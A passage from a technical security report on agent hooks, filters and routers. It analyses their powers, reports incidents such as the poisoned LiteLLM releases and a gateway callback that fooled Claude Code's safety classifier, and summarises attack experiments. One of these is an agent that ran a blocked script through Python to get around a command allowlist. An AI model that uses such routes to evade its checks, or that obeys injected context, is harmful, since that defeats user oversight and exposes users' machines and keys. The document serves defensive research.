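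A manifest lists an interceptor's permissions, but the user mostly cares about its authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the agent. Added context can influence what the agent does, so a user who accepts the "add context" permission has to consider every action the agent can take without asking for approval.

### Code that interrupts other code

Programming-language researchers have studied something very close to hooks. In aspect-oriented programming, a programmer writes a piece of code, called advice, and specifies the points in a main program where it should run. The main program doesn't mention the advice, so a programmer can add logging to a thousand functions without editing any of them. A mistake in the advice can also break all of those functions.

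Katz's *Aspect Categories and Classes of Temporal Properties* (2006) sorts aspects, which are bundles of such advice, by how much they can disturb the main program. Its running example is a system that gives children online exams about fractions.

| Class of aspect | What it may do | Example | What stays true of the main program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectative | Record information, without changing the program's data or its path | Count right and wrong answers | Nearly everything about its own data, apart from timing and what happens in the very next step |
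| Regulative | Also delay or stop the program | Refuse to start the exam for a child under 7 | Bad states that never occurred still never occur, but good results may no longer arrive |
| Weakly invasive | Change data, as long as the program resumes from a state it could have reached by itself | Reduce each fraction to its lowest terms | A condition that always held still holds if the added code maintains it |
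| Strongly invasive | Change data and leave the program in a state it could never have reached | Produce negative fractions that the exam was never designed for | Very little, without new proofs |

Such a scheme is useful because a programmer can learn something about a large program by checking a small aspect. *Aspects Preserving Properties* (Djoko Djoko, Douence and Fradet, 2009) goes further by providing a restricted language for most of its own classes of aspect. A programmer who uses the language for observers, which resemble Katz's spectative aspects, can write only observers. OpenAI's guardrails, which can only raise an alarm, follow the same approach with a much cruder interface.

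Clifton, Leavens and Noble (2007) introduced an early form of control-flow declaration, in which programmers use annotations to state that their advice does not change the main program's control flow, or changes it only in limited ways.

Dantas and Walker, in *Harmless Advice* (2006), designed a programming language whose compiler rejects advice that could change the main program's result. Harmless advice may read the program's data, print messages, slow the program down or stop it. The compiler assigns the main program a high protection level and each aspect a lower one. Code at a lower level can't write to higher-level variables or return anything to higher-level code except a value that carries no information.

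They proved that if a program passes these checks and finishes both with the advice and without it, the two runs produce the same result. Advice that stops the program from finishing can therefore still be harmless in this sense.

To test whether such limited advice was useful, Dantas and Walker rewrote a set of security policies from an earlier system for Java programs. The policies restricted which files a program could open, how much it could write and which hosts it could contact. All but one were harmless. The exception kept the network sending rate down by splitting outgoing data into small chunks, which changed what the program sent. Another policy, which was harmless, limited the rate just by making the program wait. This was a small set of policies for conventional programs, but it suggests that many security filters can work without the power to rewrite data.

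The theorem covers only the program's result, though, not the secrecy of its data, so "harmless" advice could still print a password. Katz similarly warns that a spectative aspect can expose data the main program keeps hidden.

The theorem also covers a language in which programs' only contact with the outside world is printing. But an agent can read what its components write. If a logging hook saves its log in the project folder, the model may later open the log and act on a sentence in it. Djoko Djoko and colleagues exclude reflexive main programs, which can inspect themselves, because even harmless-looking advice could redirect them. An agent that can read its own logs, settings and transcripts has much the same problem.

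### When one power amounts to another

These results can be used to test whether the eight control-flow powers are separate. Several of them are separate only if the scaffolding adds further limits.

Adding context is the clearest case. A component can use the added text to request any tool on the model's list, and the permission rules then determine whether the call needs a person's consent. The model might ignore the request, but a security limit shouldn't depend on that. Any other power that carries free text also includes the power to add context, such as a veto with a written reason, or a refusal to let the agent stop that comes with instructions for the next step. The scaffolding can separate these powers by making the component choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "path not allowed". This would also have kept the private key out of the model's context in the earlier example.

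Substituting a result goes further than adding context, because the component can also hide the real result. If it replaces a failed test report with a successful one, the model has no reason to look for the fault. Redirecting a request can go further still, because whoever runs the new destination receives the request and writes the reply, including any tool calls. A component that can choose any destination can hand the model's whole role to someone else, so a router's declaration needs to list the allowed destinations.

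A hook that can rewrite a command after a person has approved it can in effect approve commands itself. For example, a person might accept a command that lists files, and the hook might then replace it with one that uploads them. The remedy, under the principle of complete mediation, is to check the new command as if the model had just proposed it. Claude Code does this for its permission rules, but not always for its auto-mode classifier.

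Even with a second check, a hook that can rewrite freely can turn any proposed call into any other call the rules allow. If the rules let the agent push code to a shared repository without asking, the hook can turn a request to list a folder into a push. Narrower permissions would avoid this. For example, a filter that strips customers' names from searches only needs permission to delete words from one field.

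A component that can observe data can leak it if it has network access. A Claude Code hook that calls a web address works by sending the event's data there, so the only useful limit is on which addresses it may call. A component with no network access can still leak data if it can add context, by asking the model to put the data in a web request. It could even leak data through its vetoes. An outsider who runs a website that the agent visits could read each allowed request as a 1 and each missing one as a 0, if the component followed a schedule the outsider knew. This is slow, but 128 decisions are enough to leak a 128-bit key.

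An agent's veto goes beyond what Katz's regulative class allows, even though a veto looks like the safest power and Linux developers once debated whether to limit their kernel's security hooks to it. A regulative aspect may stop the program, but it may not skip one step and let the program carry on with others. A denied call in Claude Code is such a skipped step, so Katz's guarantees for regulative aspects fit a component that halts the agent better than one that vetoes single calls.

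A component can use this difference to steer the model. Suppose the model can download a library from three sites, and an attacker controls one of them. A filter that vetoes the other two will probably send the model to the attacker's site, and each veto will look like ordinary caution.

A filter can steer an agent through vetoes alone, even if the model never learns why a call failed. Suppose the scaffolding asks the model again after each veto, and 2% of the model's proposals would skip the project's tests. If the proposals are independent, a filter that rejects all the others will get one that skips the tests after 50 attempts on average. Djoko Djoko and colleagues call code that narrows a program's choices in this way a selector, and they prove that it preserves many properties that hold for every possible run of the program. This guarantees little for a language model, which will occasionally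 produce almost any text. A cap on vetoes helps more. If the scaffolding halts at the third veto and calls the user, the chance that the filter gets a proposal that skips the tests falls to about 6%.

Keeping vetoes separate from approvals is still worthwhile, but "veto" in a manifest should mean a veto with fixed reasons and a limit on repetition. Otherwise, the permission will grant more than the user expects.

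### Who can change the rules

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara has any way to access file X. Checking the permissions on the file isn't enough. One also has to check whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

Their simplest example is a computer with a register that determines which part of memory a program may use. If any program could load its own values into the register, the register would protect nothing, so the protection mechanism has to protect itself as well as the users' data. The hardware accepts new values only when a special bit is on, and only the supervising program runs with that bit on.

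For an agent component, the corresponding question is whether a veto-only filter could ever approve a call. A filter that can write to the settings file can register a second hook that approves everything, just as the formatter could. Even if that file is protected, the filter may be able to edit an existing hook's script or, if the scripts are protected too, a library that one of them loads. Discarding the filter's "approve" answers would not prevent any of these changes, because each is an ordinary file write.

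The component could also get the model to make the change. A filter that can't access files but can add context can suggest that the model "fix" the settings, and the model's editing tool may have access to them. The scaffolding therefore has to protect its settings, manifests and component code from the agent's tools as well as from the components. Changes to any of the three should go through a separate path that requires a person.

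### Should trusted code have limits?

There is a serious case against limiting interceptors, because every protection system has to trust some of its code. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, the supervising program takes part in every protection mechanism, and if it makes mistakes, the mechanisms fail. In an agent, the scaffolding is the supervisor, and its hooks and filters help it control an unreliable model. Also, as Nous Research points out, anyone who can install a hook can usually already run code as that user.

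Limits also have drawbacks. A filter can't check a file it can't read. More checking adds code to the part of the system that most needs to be simple, and Saltzer and Schroeder's first principle is to keep that part small. At Tymshare, each new clause that let programs open more files created security holes in previously safe programs, and each new restriction broke working programs. If the power to add a sentence can amount to the power to use any tool, a list of powers may reassure users more than it protects them. On this view, developers should focus on choosing good components and reviewing them.

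This argument errs by treating trust mainly as a judgment about intentions. Tymshare rightly trusted its compiler, since nobody had written it to do harm. But the compiler destroyed the billing records because it held a right it didn't need for the job it was doing. A hook's author can make the same kind of mistake, and least privilege limits the damage without anyone having to suspect the author.

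Trust also applies to a particular version. A user who installs a formatter today doesn't know what next month's version will do. If the formatter's declaration covers only the text of edited files, an update that adds network access has to request it, and the scaffolding can ask the user again. Without a declaration, the update gets network access without the user being asked.

Suppliers can also lose control of their code. If an attacker takes over the account that publishes a formatter, trusting the original author no longer protects the user, and the attacker gets whatever rights the formatter had. With enforced limits, the attacker could spoil the formatting of some files or insert malicious code into them, which is still serious. Without limits, the attacker could also take the user's access keys and approve the agent's commands. The argument that a hook can already run code as the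 user describes how current frameworks load hooks, but it doesn't show that they have to load them that way.

The objection is partly right. The loader, the permission check and the code that enforces the declarations all need full trust, and a few security filters need to read nearly everything. The worry about complexity is also fair, and it is a reason to prefer limits that take very little code, such as discarding an answer that a component isn't permitted to give. But a formatter doesn't belong in the trusted part of the system just because it runs in the same place as the permission check.

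## Reported failures in scaffolding components

Most of the well-documented failures of hooks, filters and routers involve Claude Code or LiteLLM, a widely used router, partly because the developers of both publish details when something goes wrong. In some cases, attackers or security researchers took control of a component. In others, an ordinary programming mistake caused a component to do harm without an attacker.

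### Claude Code project files

A project can include a Claude Code settings file that gives everyone who downloads the project the same hooks. Anyone who can change the project's files can therefore add a hook. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), from the security company Check Point, tested the risk to a developer who opens a stranger's project. They wrote a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code displayed a dialog about trusting the folder, which mentioned running files "with your permission". When they accepted, the calculator opened immediately, with no further prompt. An attacker could have run any program with the developer's rights.

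The hook's entry declared an event and a command, but the dialog didn't mention hooks, and nothing limited what the command could do. Anthropic's fix in August 2025 was a clearer warning.

A project's settings file could also approve the project's own MCP servers in advance. Claude Code starts many MCP servers by running a command, and it normally asks the user before starting one that a project supplies. If the settings had already approved a server, Claude Code ran its command before the user had answered the trust dialog. This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536. Since September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's answer regardless of the project's settings.

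Another setting (CVE-2026-21852) changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. One line in a project's file could therefore redirect those requests, as a router can. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the dialog, and each included the user's API key, the secret that identifies the paying account. With a stolen key, Donenfeld and Vanunu could read and change files that other developers had stored in the same shared workspace. Some of those files were not supposed to be downloadable, but Claude would make downloadable copies when asked. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025 by holding back all requests until the user accepts the dialog.

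Anthropic made all three fixes before Check Point published its demonstrations. Each fix changes what Claude Code asks the user or when it asks, but none reduces what a hook can do once the user has agreed. Security therefore depends heavily on how carefully people read a project's settings. Donenfeld and Vanunu think developers mostly regard these files as harmless metadata and review them less strictly than code.

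### Plugins that differed from the reviewed version

Plugin marketplaces try to prevent harmful updates by pinning each plugin to a version that a reviewer has read. The marketplace records that version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies it, and the agent should install only that version. *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026 by AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never checked what they had received. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, without the user clicking anything, while the agent still recorded the pinned version.

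According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the repair is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned version and stops if they differ. Anthropic included a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI included one in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

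The loader failed, and every protection scheme has to trust the loader. The pin declared which code should run, but not what that code could do. A substituted plugin would therefore have had all the rights of the employee using the agent, and AIR points out that the plugin's author would need no further flaw to reach the employee's data. An attacker would first need control of a repository, but this isn't very hard to get. AIR's earlier research covered the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills, which affected 134,000 agents.

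AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem. That is hard to accept, because attackers had poisoned LiteLLM six months earlier.

### Two poisoned releases of LiteLLM

BerriAI's LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 model providers. Companies often run it as a gateway, a shared server that holds their provider keys, routes requests and applies filters. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Both contained code that collected access keys, database passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own.

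PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner BerriAI had used to check its own software for vulnerabilities. A scanner only needs to read code, so compromising one shouldn't have allowed attackers to publish a release.

Estimates of the damage differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads, and its figures are probably better because it runs the service. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these appear in an AI-generated summary. A download doesn't prove that the attackers obtained anything useful.

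The malicious code in LiteLLM used the access to resources that any installed Python package has, and Python packages don't declare that access. It didn't need a router's position between agent and model. Users who had already pinned their version were unaffected, including those who ran BerriAI's official gateway image. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest. It now recommends that developers lock their versions and wait a few days before installing new releases.

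Attackers struck again on October 21, 2026, this time through BerriAI's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an experimental platform whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The platform only needed to open pull requests, which a person can accept or reject, but its token belonged to the owner of BerriAI's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights.

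In May, someone at BerriAI accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key. The company removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On October 10, an attacker used it to extract the owner's token, which gave access to every repository, and then collected two engineers' tokens. Eleven days later, the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

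BerriAI normally required an account locked to a physical device in its office to approve releases, but it had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the rule might not have helped, because anyone with the owner's token could have removed it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem, in which a safeguard is only as strong as the control over who can change it.

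BerriAI removed the Python package within two hours and the last gateway images within three. It began revoking all its tokens, and LiteLLM has since stopped signing releases with a stored key. Jensen and Wang emphasise the failure to revoke the master key. The scope of the token mattered at least as much, because if it had only allowed opening pull requests, someone else would have had to approve the attacker's changes.

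### A callback that forged the model's replies

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes an attack that did use the router's position. The company's researchers found three flaws that together let an ordinary user of a gateway become its administrator and run code on the server. One flaw involved a list, attached to each user's key, that was meant to restrict which gateway functions the key could reach. But one check in the gateway also granted access to any function on the list, and users could write the list themselves, so they could gain access to every function by listing them all. Any system of declarations could repeat this mistake if it treats a component's requests as approved permissions.

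Another flaw was in LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which are filters that an administrator uploads as Python code. The gateway ran them in a supposedly restricted environment that still gave them Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and load libraries. BerriAI moved the filters into a stricter sandbox in April 2026. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported that another flaw in the same feature let a filter's code run with the highest rights on the server. Shriki's team had also scanned about 3,000 gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

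Once in control of a gateway, Obsidian's researchers installed a callback, a function that LiteLLM runs on every request and reply. They connected Claude Code to the gateway in auto mode, and the test user typed only "hello". The callback replaced the model's reply with a tool call written by the researchers. Claude Code sent the call to the auto-mode classifier for review, but this request passed through the same gateway, where the callback altered the context to make the call look acceptable. Claude Code then ran the call, which gave the researchers remote control of the user's machine. The callback removed the evidence from the next request to the model.

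The callback could only read and change text as it passed through the gateway. Because that text included both the model's reply and the safety check, the callback could approve any command. Nothing declared the callback's powers. LiteLLM loads callbacks from a configuration file, and they don't appear in the administrator's interface.

With version 1.83.14, released on April 25, 2026, BerriAI finished fixing the three flaws. The fixes make a malicious callback harder to install but do not change what an installed callback can do. The operator of a third-party gateway can do the same things without exploiting any flaw.

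Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that the lab's decoy servers received more than 2,000 requests between April and June 2026. The senders were trying to make the LiteLLM gateway send its master key to a server they controlled. BerriAI had patched the underlying flaw in 2024, but most of the requests targeted a part of the gateway that the patch didn't cover. Decoys record attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how many real gateways lost their keys.

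### Filters that let actions through

*Claude Code PreToolUse Hook Security Pitfalls & Reference Guide*, by gwpl, describes a failure that involved no attacker. A hook was supposed to block three kinds of command, including global installations of JavaScript packages. For every other command it returned "allow", which its author apparently understood as "no objection", but Claude Code treated it as approval. The agent then sent a termination signal to an unrelated process without anyone's agreement. The call took 327 milliseconds, too little time for a person to have answered a prompt.

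gwpl's remedy is for the hook to give no opinion on commands it doesn't block, so that the normal permission check continues. The guide describes "allow" as skipping all the permission rules. Under Anthropic's current rules, a deny rule would still apply, but few users would have thought to write one for this command. The hook's author wanted only a veto and had no way to tell Claude Code so.

Other authors made the opposite mistake and returned "defer" to express no opinion, although that answer pauses the call. Aident's *Claude Code Tool Result Missing?* gathers reports from users whose calls then never produced a result. One user reproduced the problem with file writes and shell commands. Another found that all eight of the agent's questions to the user had stalled in the desktop app, while thousands of other calls finished normally. Leaving out the decision solved the problem for the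 first user, but Aident cautions that these reports don't establish a single cause.

A filter can also make the right decision and fail to communicate it. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user described a hook that blocked `git push`, the command that uploads code to a shared repository. The hook pasted the blocked command into its reply, which can easily make the reply unreadable to a program, for instance if the command contains quotation marks. Cursor 2.5.17 let the command run when it couldn't read the reply. This bug was particularly bad because it occurred only after the hook had decided to block something. A Cursor representative agreed that for security hooks "fail-open behavior is the wrong default" and passed the report to the developers. The user worked around the bug by building the reply with a program that correctly handles characters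 such as quotation marks.

Claude Code lets most actions continue after a hook fails, and some developers choose this behaviour. One Rust agent toolkit, documented on docs.rs, waits 30 seconds for a hook by default and then allows the action. Its developers reason that a faulty hook should never block a session permanently. This is sensible for a formatter, but it makes a security filter unreliable.

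Timeouts are also more likely when an agent proposes many commands at once. Suppose a filter needs 4 seconds per command, the scaffolding runs the checks one at a time, and the 30-second limit starts when the model proposes the commands. If the model proposes ten commands at once, the seventh check finishes after 28 seconds and the eighth would finish after 32, so the last three commands run unchecked. The filter's author might never see this, because a test on one command finishes well within the limit.

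### Components that recorded secrets

A component that only observes can expose secrets by copying too much. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes guardrails that returned the entire request they had inspected, when a short verdict would have been enough. LiteLLM logged whatever a guardrail returned, including the request's headers, which can contain API keys. As a result, readable keys ended up in spending logs and monitoring systems, where anyone in the company with access could have read them.

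BerriAI traced the fault to its logging code, which didn't remove the headers, and fixed it in version 1.82.3. It advised affected users to replace any keys that might have leaked. A guardrail that checks a prompt for offensive language doesn't need the headers, but its author had no way to request only the prompt.

Braintrust makes monitoring software for AI applications. Its component for recording LiteLLM calls could store the provider's credentials along with the other details of a call. According to Braintrust's *litellm instrumentation may record provider credentials*, the fixed version records only fields on a list of known safe fields. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. LiteLLM lets each provider define its own fields, so a list of forbidden fields would miss any credential with an unfamiliar name. With a list of permitted fields, the likely mistake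 is leaving a detail out of the log.

### Routers that mishandled requests

Routers constantly use control-flow powers, and a small error in using them can affect every agent connected to the router. LiteLLM has published accounts of several such incidents from 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Power | What the router did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 23 | Veto | Checked permissions against an out-of-date list of Anthropic's models | Some users couldn't use a newly added model for about 3 hours |
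| February 24 | Redirect | Sent follow-up requests to an account other than the one that had handled the first request | The provider couldn't decrypt the model's earlier reasoning, and the requests failed |
| July 4 to 10 | Rewrite | Moved certain instructions to a different part of each Claude Code request | Answers stayed correct, but customers who reported the fault spent two to three times as much |
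| September 7 to 9 | Force another step | Retried a failing provider and kept a growing record of the attempts | One customer's servers crashed repeatedly |

The July accident shows that a rewrite can do harm without changing a request's meaning. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and can reuse. LiteLLM moved the instructions, which made much of each conversation look new, and the share of requests that benefited from reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Every request still succeeded, so the first visible symptom was a higher bill. BerriAI corrected the fault in version 1.91.2.

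The September accident began when a developer changed one line so that LiteLLM would remove credentials from its records of failed attempts. The change also made the record roughly double in size with each retry. At that rate, a one-kilobyte record grows past 27 gigabytes after 25 retries, and LiteLLM did try to reserve 27 gigabytes for a single piece of text. The crashes happened only when an unrelated database was also unreachable, which is probably why ordinary testing missed them. BerriAI had already written a fix but left it out of the stable release that the customer installed, and had to add it in version 1.100.1.

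A hook that blocks an agent from stopping could cause a similar runaway. If the hook requires all tests to pass and one can't, the agent may keep working until something else interrupts it. There seem to be no good public case reports of such loops. The loops may be rare, or users may just close the program and fix the hook.

### Failures that nobody reports

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many times hooks and filters run or how often they make the wrong decision. The number of reports depends heavily on who looks for failures and who is willing to publish them. For example, LiteLLM's blog has 17 posts labelled as incident reports, but a competitor with the same faults and no such blog would appear to have had no incidents.

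The kind of fault also affects whether anyone notices it. Three of LiteLLM's accidents in February 2026 made requests fail outright, and each lasted about three hours. The rewriting fault in July lasted six days, and LiteLLM lists the duration of the guardrail fault that exposed API keys as "unknown". This broadly fits Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people complain about wrongly blocked actions and overlook wrongly allowed ones. However, another fault that broke connections to providers also took six days to fix.

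According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the poisoned LiteLLM release in March 2026 was discovered only because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the host machine crashed. More careful attackers would have avoided the crash, and the release might have gone unnoticed for much longer. FutureSearch, which first reported the release to PyPI, gives its account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

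Wrong approvals are especially hard to find afterwards. gwpl notes that Claude Code's conversation history didn't record hooks' decisions, so a command approved by a hook looked much like one approved by a person. The user had to work out what happened from the 327 milliseconds and the hook's source code.

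## Attack experiments on hooks and measurements of routers

In 2026, several groups ran attack experiments on hooks and on the third-party routers that carry agents' traffic. Unlike incident reports, experiments can show how often an attack works, because researchers can count the attempts that fail. The success rates depend on which attacks the researchers chose to try, so comparisons within one experiment are usually more informative than its overall success rate.

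### Harmful updates to a trusted plugin

In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues considered an attacker who can only publish a plugin in a public marketplace. The attacker has no access to the user's machine, doesn't exploit a bug in the framework, and can't force anyone to install anything. The first version of the plugin is harmless, but after people install it, the attacker releases an update that adds or changes a hook under the same plugin name. In a trial with Claude Code, an update added three hooks to an installed plugin, and Claude Code loaded them without telling the user or asking for approval.

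The researchers wrote 40 attack cases and ran each one in 25 combinations of seven frameworks and five model services. All 1,000 runs took place in disposable environments with fake files and credentials. A run counted as a success only if a separate check found every intended effect on the machine. 77.0% of the runs succeeded, and another 3.4% produced some of the effects. The success rate ranged from 52.5% in Claude Code to 92.5% in Hermes, with Codex at 65.0%.

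No framework explicitly blocked any run, but some attacks still failed. In about 18% of runs, the malicious hook never fired. Other attacks failed after the hook had started, mostly because of restrictions in the environment, such as network or file system rules. Attempts to give an outsider remote control of the machine succeeded in 66.7% of runs in Hermes, 12.5% in Claude Code and none in Codex.

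The choice of model made little difference in some frameworks. Codex had the same success rate with every model tested, and Claude Code's rates had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points. In OpenHarness, however, the rate was 62.5% with one model service and 85.0% with another. Li and colleagues attribute the larger differences to how often each model used the tools that trigger the hooks.

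These figures assume that the user has installed the plugin and received the update. They estimate how likely an attack is to work after it reaches a machine, not how many users it would reach.

### The powers behind ten objectives

Li and colleagues divided their attacks into ten objectives. The table sorts these by the kind of power each needs and gives the average success rate across the seven frameworks.

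| Objective | What the hook does | Power it needs | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential collection | Gathers passwords and access keys | Resource | 85.0% |
| Data exfiltration | Sends other private data to an outsider | Resource | 86.3% |
| Resource hijacking | Uses the machine's computing power | Resource | 93.4% |
| Command and control | Lets an outsider direct the machine | Resource | 41.7% |
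| Tampering | Changes the project's source code | Resource | 80.4% |
| Evasion | Changes files to avoid detection | Resource | 70.9% |
| Propagation | Copies itself into neighbouring projects | Resource | 81.6% |
| Persistence | Writes itself into configuration files | Resource, leading to control-flow | 55.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Changes the configuration that the framework enforces | Resource, leading to control-flow | 93.5% |
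| Manipulation | Replaces a tool's output before the model reads it | Control-flow | 71.4% |

A framework that only discarded undeclared answers from hooks would directly stop one of these objectives, manipulation. The other nine work through files, the network or processes, so stopping them requires a barrier around the hook's program. Privilege escalation had the highest success rate, which is a strong reason to protect the settings files from the components those files control.

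Control-flow powers could still be important. The researchers kept only objectives that a shell command could achieve and that matched a known type of cyberattack, so their list has no separate entry for a hook that approves a dangerous command or steers the agent by vetoing safe ones.

In one of Li and colleagues' manipulation cases, a user asked for a security check of some code. The checking tool found passwords written into the source and a flaw that let outsiders run commands. A hook replaced this output with a report of zero vulnerabilities, and the model told the user that the code was safe. Li and colleagues recommend that frameworks keep a tool's original output and record any change a hook makes to it. With such a record, someone could at least discover the deception later.

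### Hooks that could only add text

A second experiment compared hooks that acted by themselves with hooks that needed the model's help. It used 50 targets from a collection of attacks hidden in tool descriptions, all with Claude Code and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one version, the hook carried out the harmful action itself and succeeded in 46 of 50 cases, or 92%. In the other, the hook could only put misleading text in front of the model, which then had to call a tool. This version succeeded in 28 cases, or 56%. (The 92% is much higher than Claude Code's 52.5% in the main experiment because the cases were different.)

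Part of the gap arises because the model has to cooperate in the second version, which is the explanation Li and colleagues give. Another part arises because the text-only hook never started in 12 of the 50 cases. The researchers had assigned most of these hooks to events at random, and some of the events may not have occurred. Of the 38 hooks that did start, 28 (74%) succeeded, so the model was a weaker barrier than the overall success rate of 56% suggests.

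The text-only hooks used only one control-flow power, adding context, and the agent carried out the rest of the attack with its own tools. If a framework blocked a malicious hook's access to files and the network but still let it add text, the attacker could switch to a text-only hook, and more than half of the attacks in this experiment would still have worked. Another model might refuse more often, but the result supports treating "add context" as a serious permission.

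### Separate approval for new hooks

Li and colleagues also worked out that success on the 50 targets would fall from 92% to 0% if a plugin's new hooks could not inherit the user's earlier approval of the plugin.

They call this result structural, meaning it follows from the design. If the framework won't load a new hook without fresh approval, and nobody gives it, the hook can't run. No users took part, so the 0% doesn't measure how people would answer the approval question. If 80% of users clicked "accept" without reading, the attack success rate among all users would be about 74%, and the rule would stop a fifth of the attacks.

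The rule also has to react to the right changes. The attacker in this study changes the plugin's hook configuration. Another attacker might instead change the script that an existing hook starts, which a rule that checks only for new entries would miss. Li and colleagues therefore suggest a signature covering both the manifest and the code. But if every code change needed approval, users would have to approve each bug fix and would probably stop reading the prompts.

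Enforced declarations would avoid most of these prompts. The old limits would still apply to the new code, so the framework would need to prompt only when an update requests more permissions, much as Chrome does for browser extensions.

Scanning the updates for malicious code worked less well. The researchers tested three scanners on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, found none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a code scanner that the researchers ran with five general rules they chose, found 19. A set of rules they wrote specifically for hooks found 20. Together, the three found 21 and missed 19 (47.5%), because Semgrep and the hook rules mostly caught the same plugins. The scanners raised no false alarms, but the harmless plugins were simple ones that the researchers made for the test.

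A scanner has to recognise harmful intent in code that may look much like a useful plugin's. An enforced declaration avoids that problem. If a formatter has no right to use the network, the framework can block its requests without determining their purpose.

### Protections that coding agents already have

Most protections in current agents limit the model's actions. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examined ten security mechanisms in 40 coding agents. None of the ten limits what a hook may do. Of the 400 combinations of agent and mechanism, the researchers confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 and was missing in 83, and they couldn't settle the other 112. A little over half of the 205 were off by default. For closed-source products, 53% of the combinations remained unresolved, so customers often couldn't find out what a product enforces.

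They then tested nine of the mechanisms in six agents, all using GLM-5.2. The 23 programming tasks contained traps in places an agent would come across, such as project files and tool descriptions. In one task, the agent had to repair a job scheduler, and the maintenance notes falsely presented emptying the job queue as a necessary step. The user's instructions were always legitimate, and the agent could finish the work without falling into the trap.

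Each agent attempted each task ten times per setting, for 2,500 trials. Afterwards, programs outside the agent's environment checked which parts of the work it had completed and which harmful effects had occurred. The table shows the share of these checks that were positive with each mechanism off and on.

| Mechanism | Harmful effects, off → on | Work completed, off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic approval of actions | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
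| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
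| Filter for injected instructions (one agent) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Unlike the others, automatic approval removes a safeguard when it is switched on. When it was off, a second AI model reviewed the agent's requests in place of a person, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how careful human users are.

Network isolation almost eliminated the harmful effects but prevented a lot of legitimate work. In one task, the agent had to install packages from an online registry, and the installation secretly sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the installation and the leak, because the limit applied to the whole agent, which needed the network for its job. A formatter doesn't need the registry, so the framework could cut off the formatter's network access without losing any of this work. The benchmark didn't test limits on single components, but its results suggest that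 they would often block less legitimate work than limits on the entire agent.

Limits on file paths reduced the rate of harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex, but in Claude Code the rate was 97.5% with or without them. Both products could still truthfully list the feature. The value of a declaration such as "writes only inside the project folder" would likewise depend on the code that enforces it, and somebody has to test that code with real attempts to get around it.

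A list of permitted commands can fail if it includes an interpreter. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run a harmful checking script because the script wasn't on the list. The agent then ran the same script through Python, which was on the list. A component that is allowed to start Python or a shell can run almost anything, so if its manifest grants that permission, the component also needs to run in a sandbox.

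The agents completed slightly more of their work with the list of forbidden commands on, partly because the list stopped them from copying a secret signing key into reports that weren't supposed to contain it. Gemini CLI, by contrast, refused to start when the project was untrusted, which prevented every harmful effect but also meant that it did no work.

### Counting malicious routers

People send their agents' requests through a third-party router because it is cheaper, because one account covers many models, or because a provider doesn't sell directly in their country. The router's connections to the agent and to the provider are both encrypted, but the router itself has the whole conversation in readable form and can change both requests and responses.

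Liu, Shou and colleagues published tests of 428 such routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026). They bought access to 28 from online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a developer's detailed reading of the study, the researchers opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, gave it programming tasks, and ran every tool call that came back.

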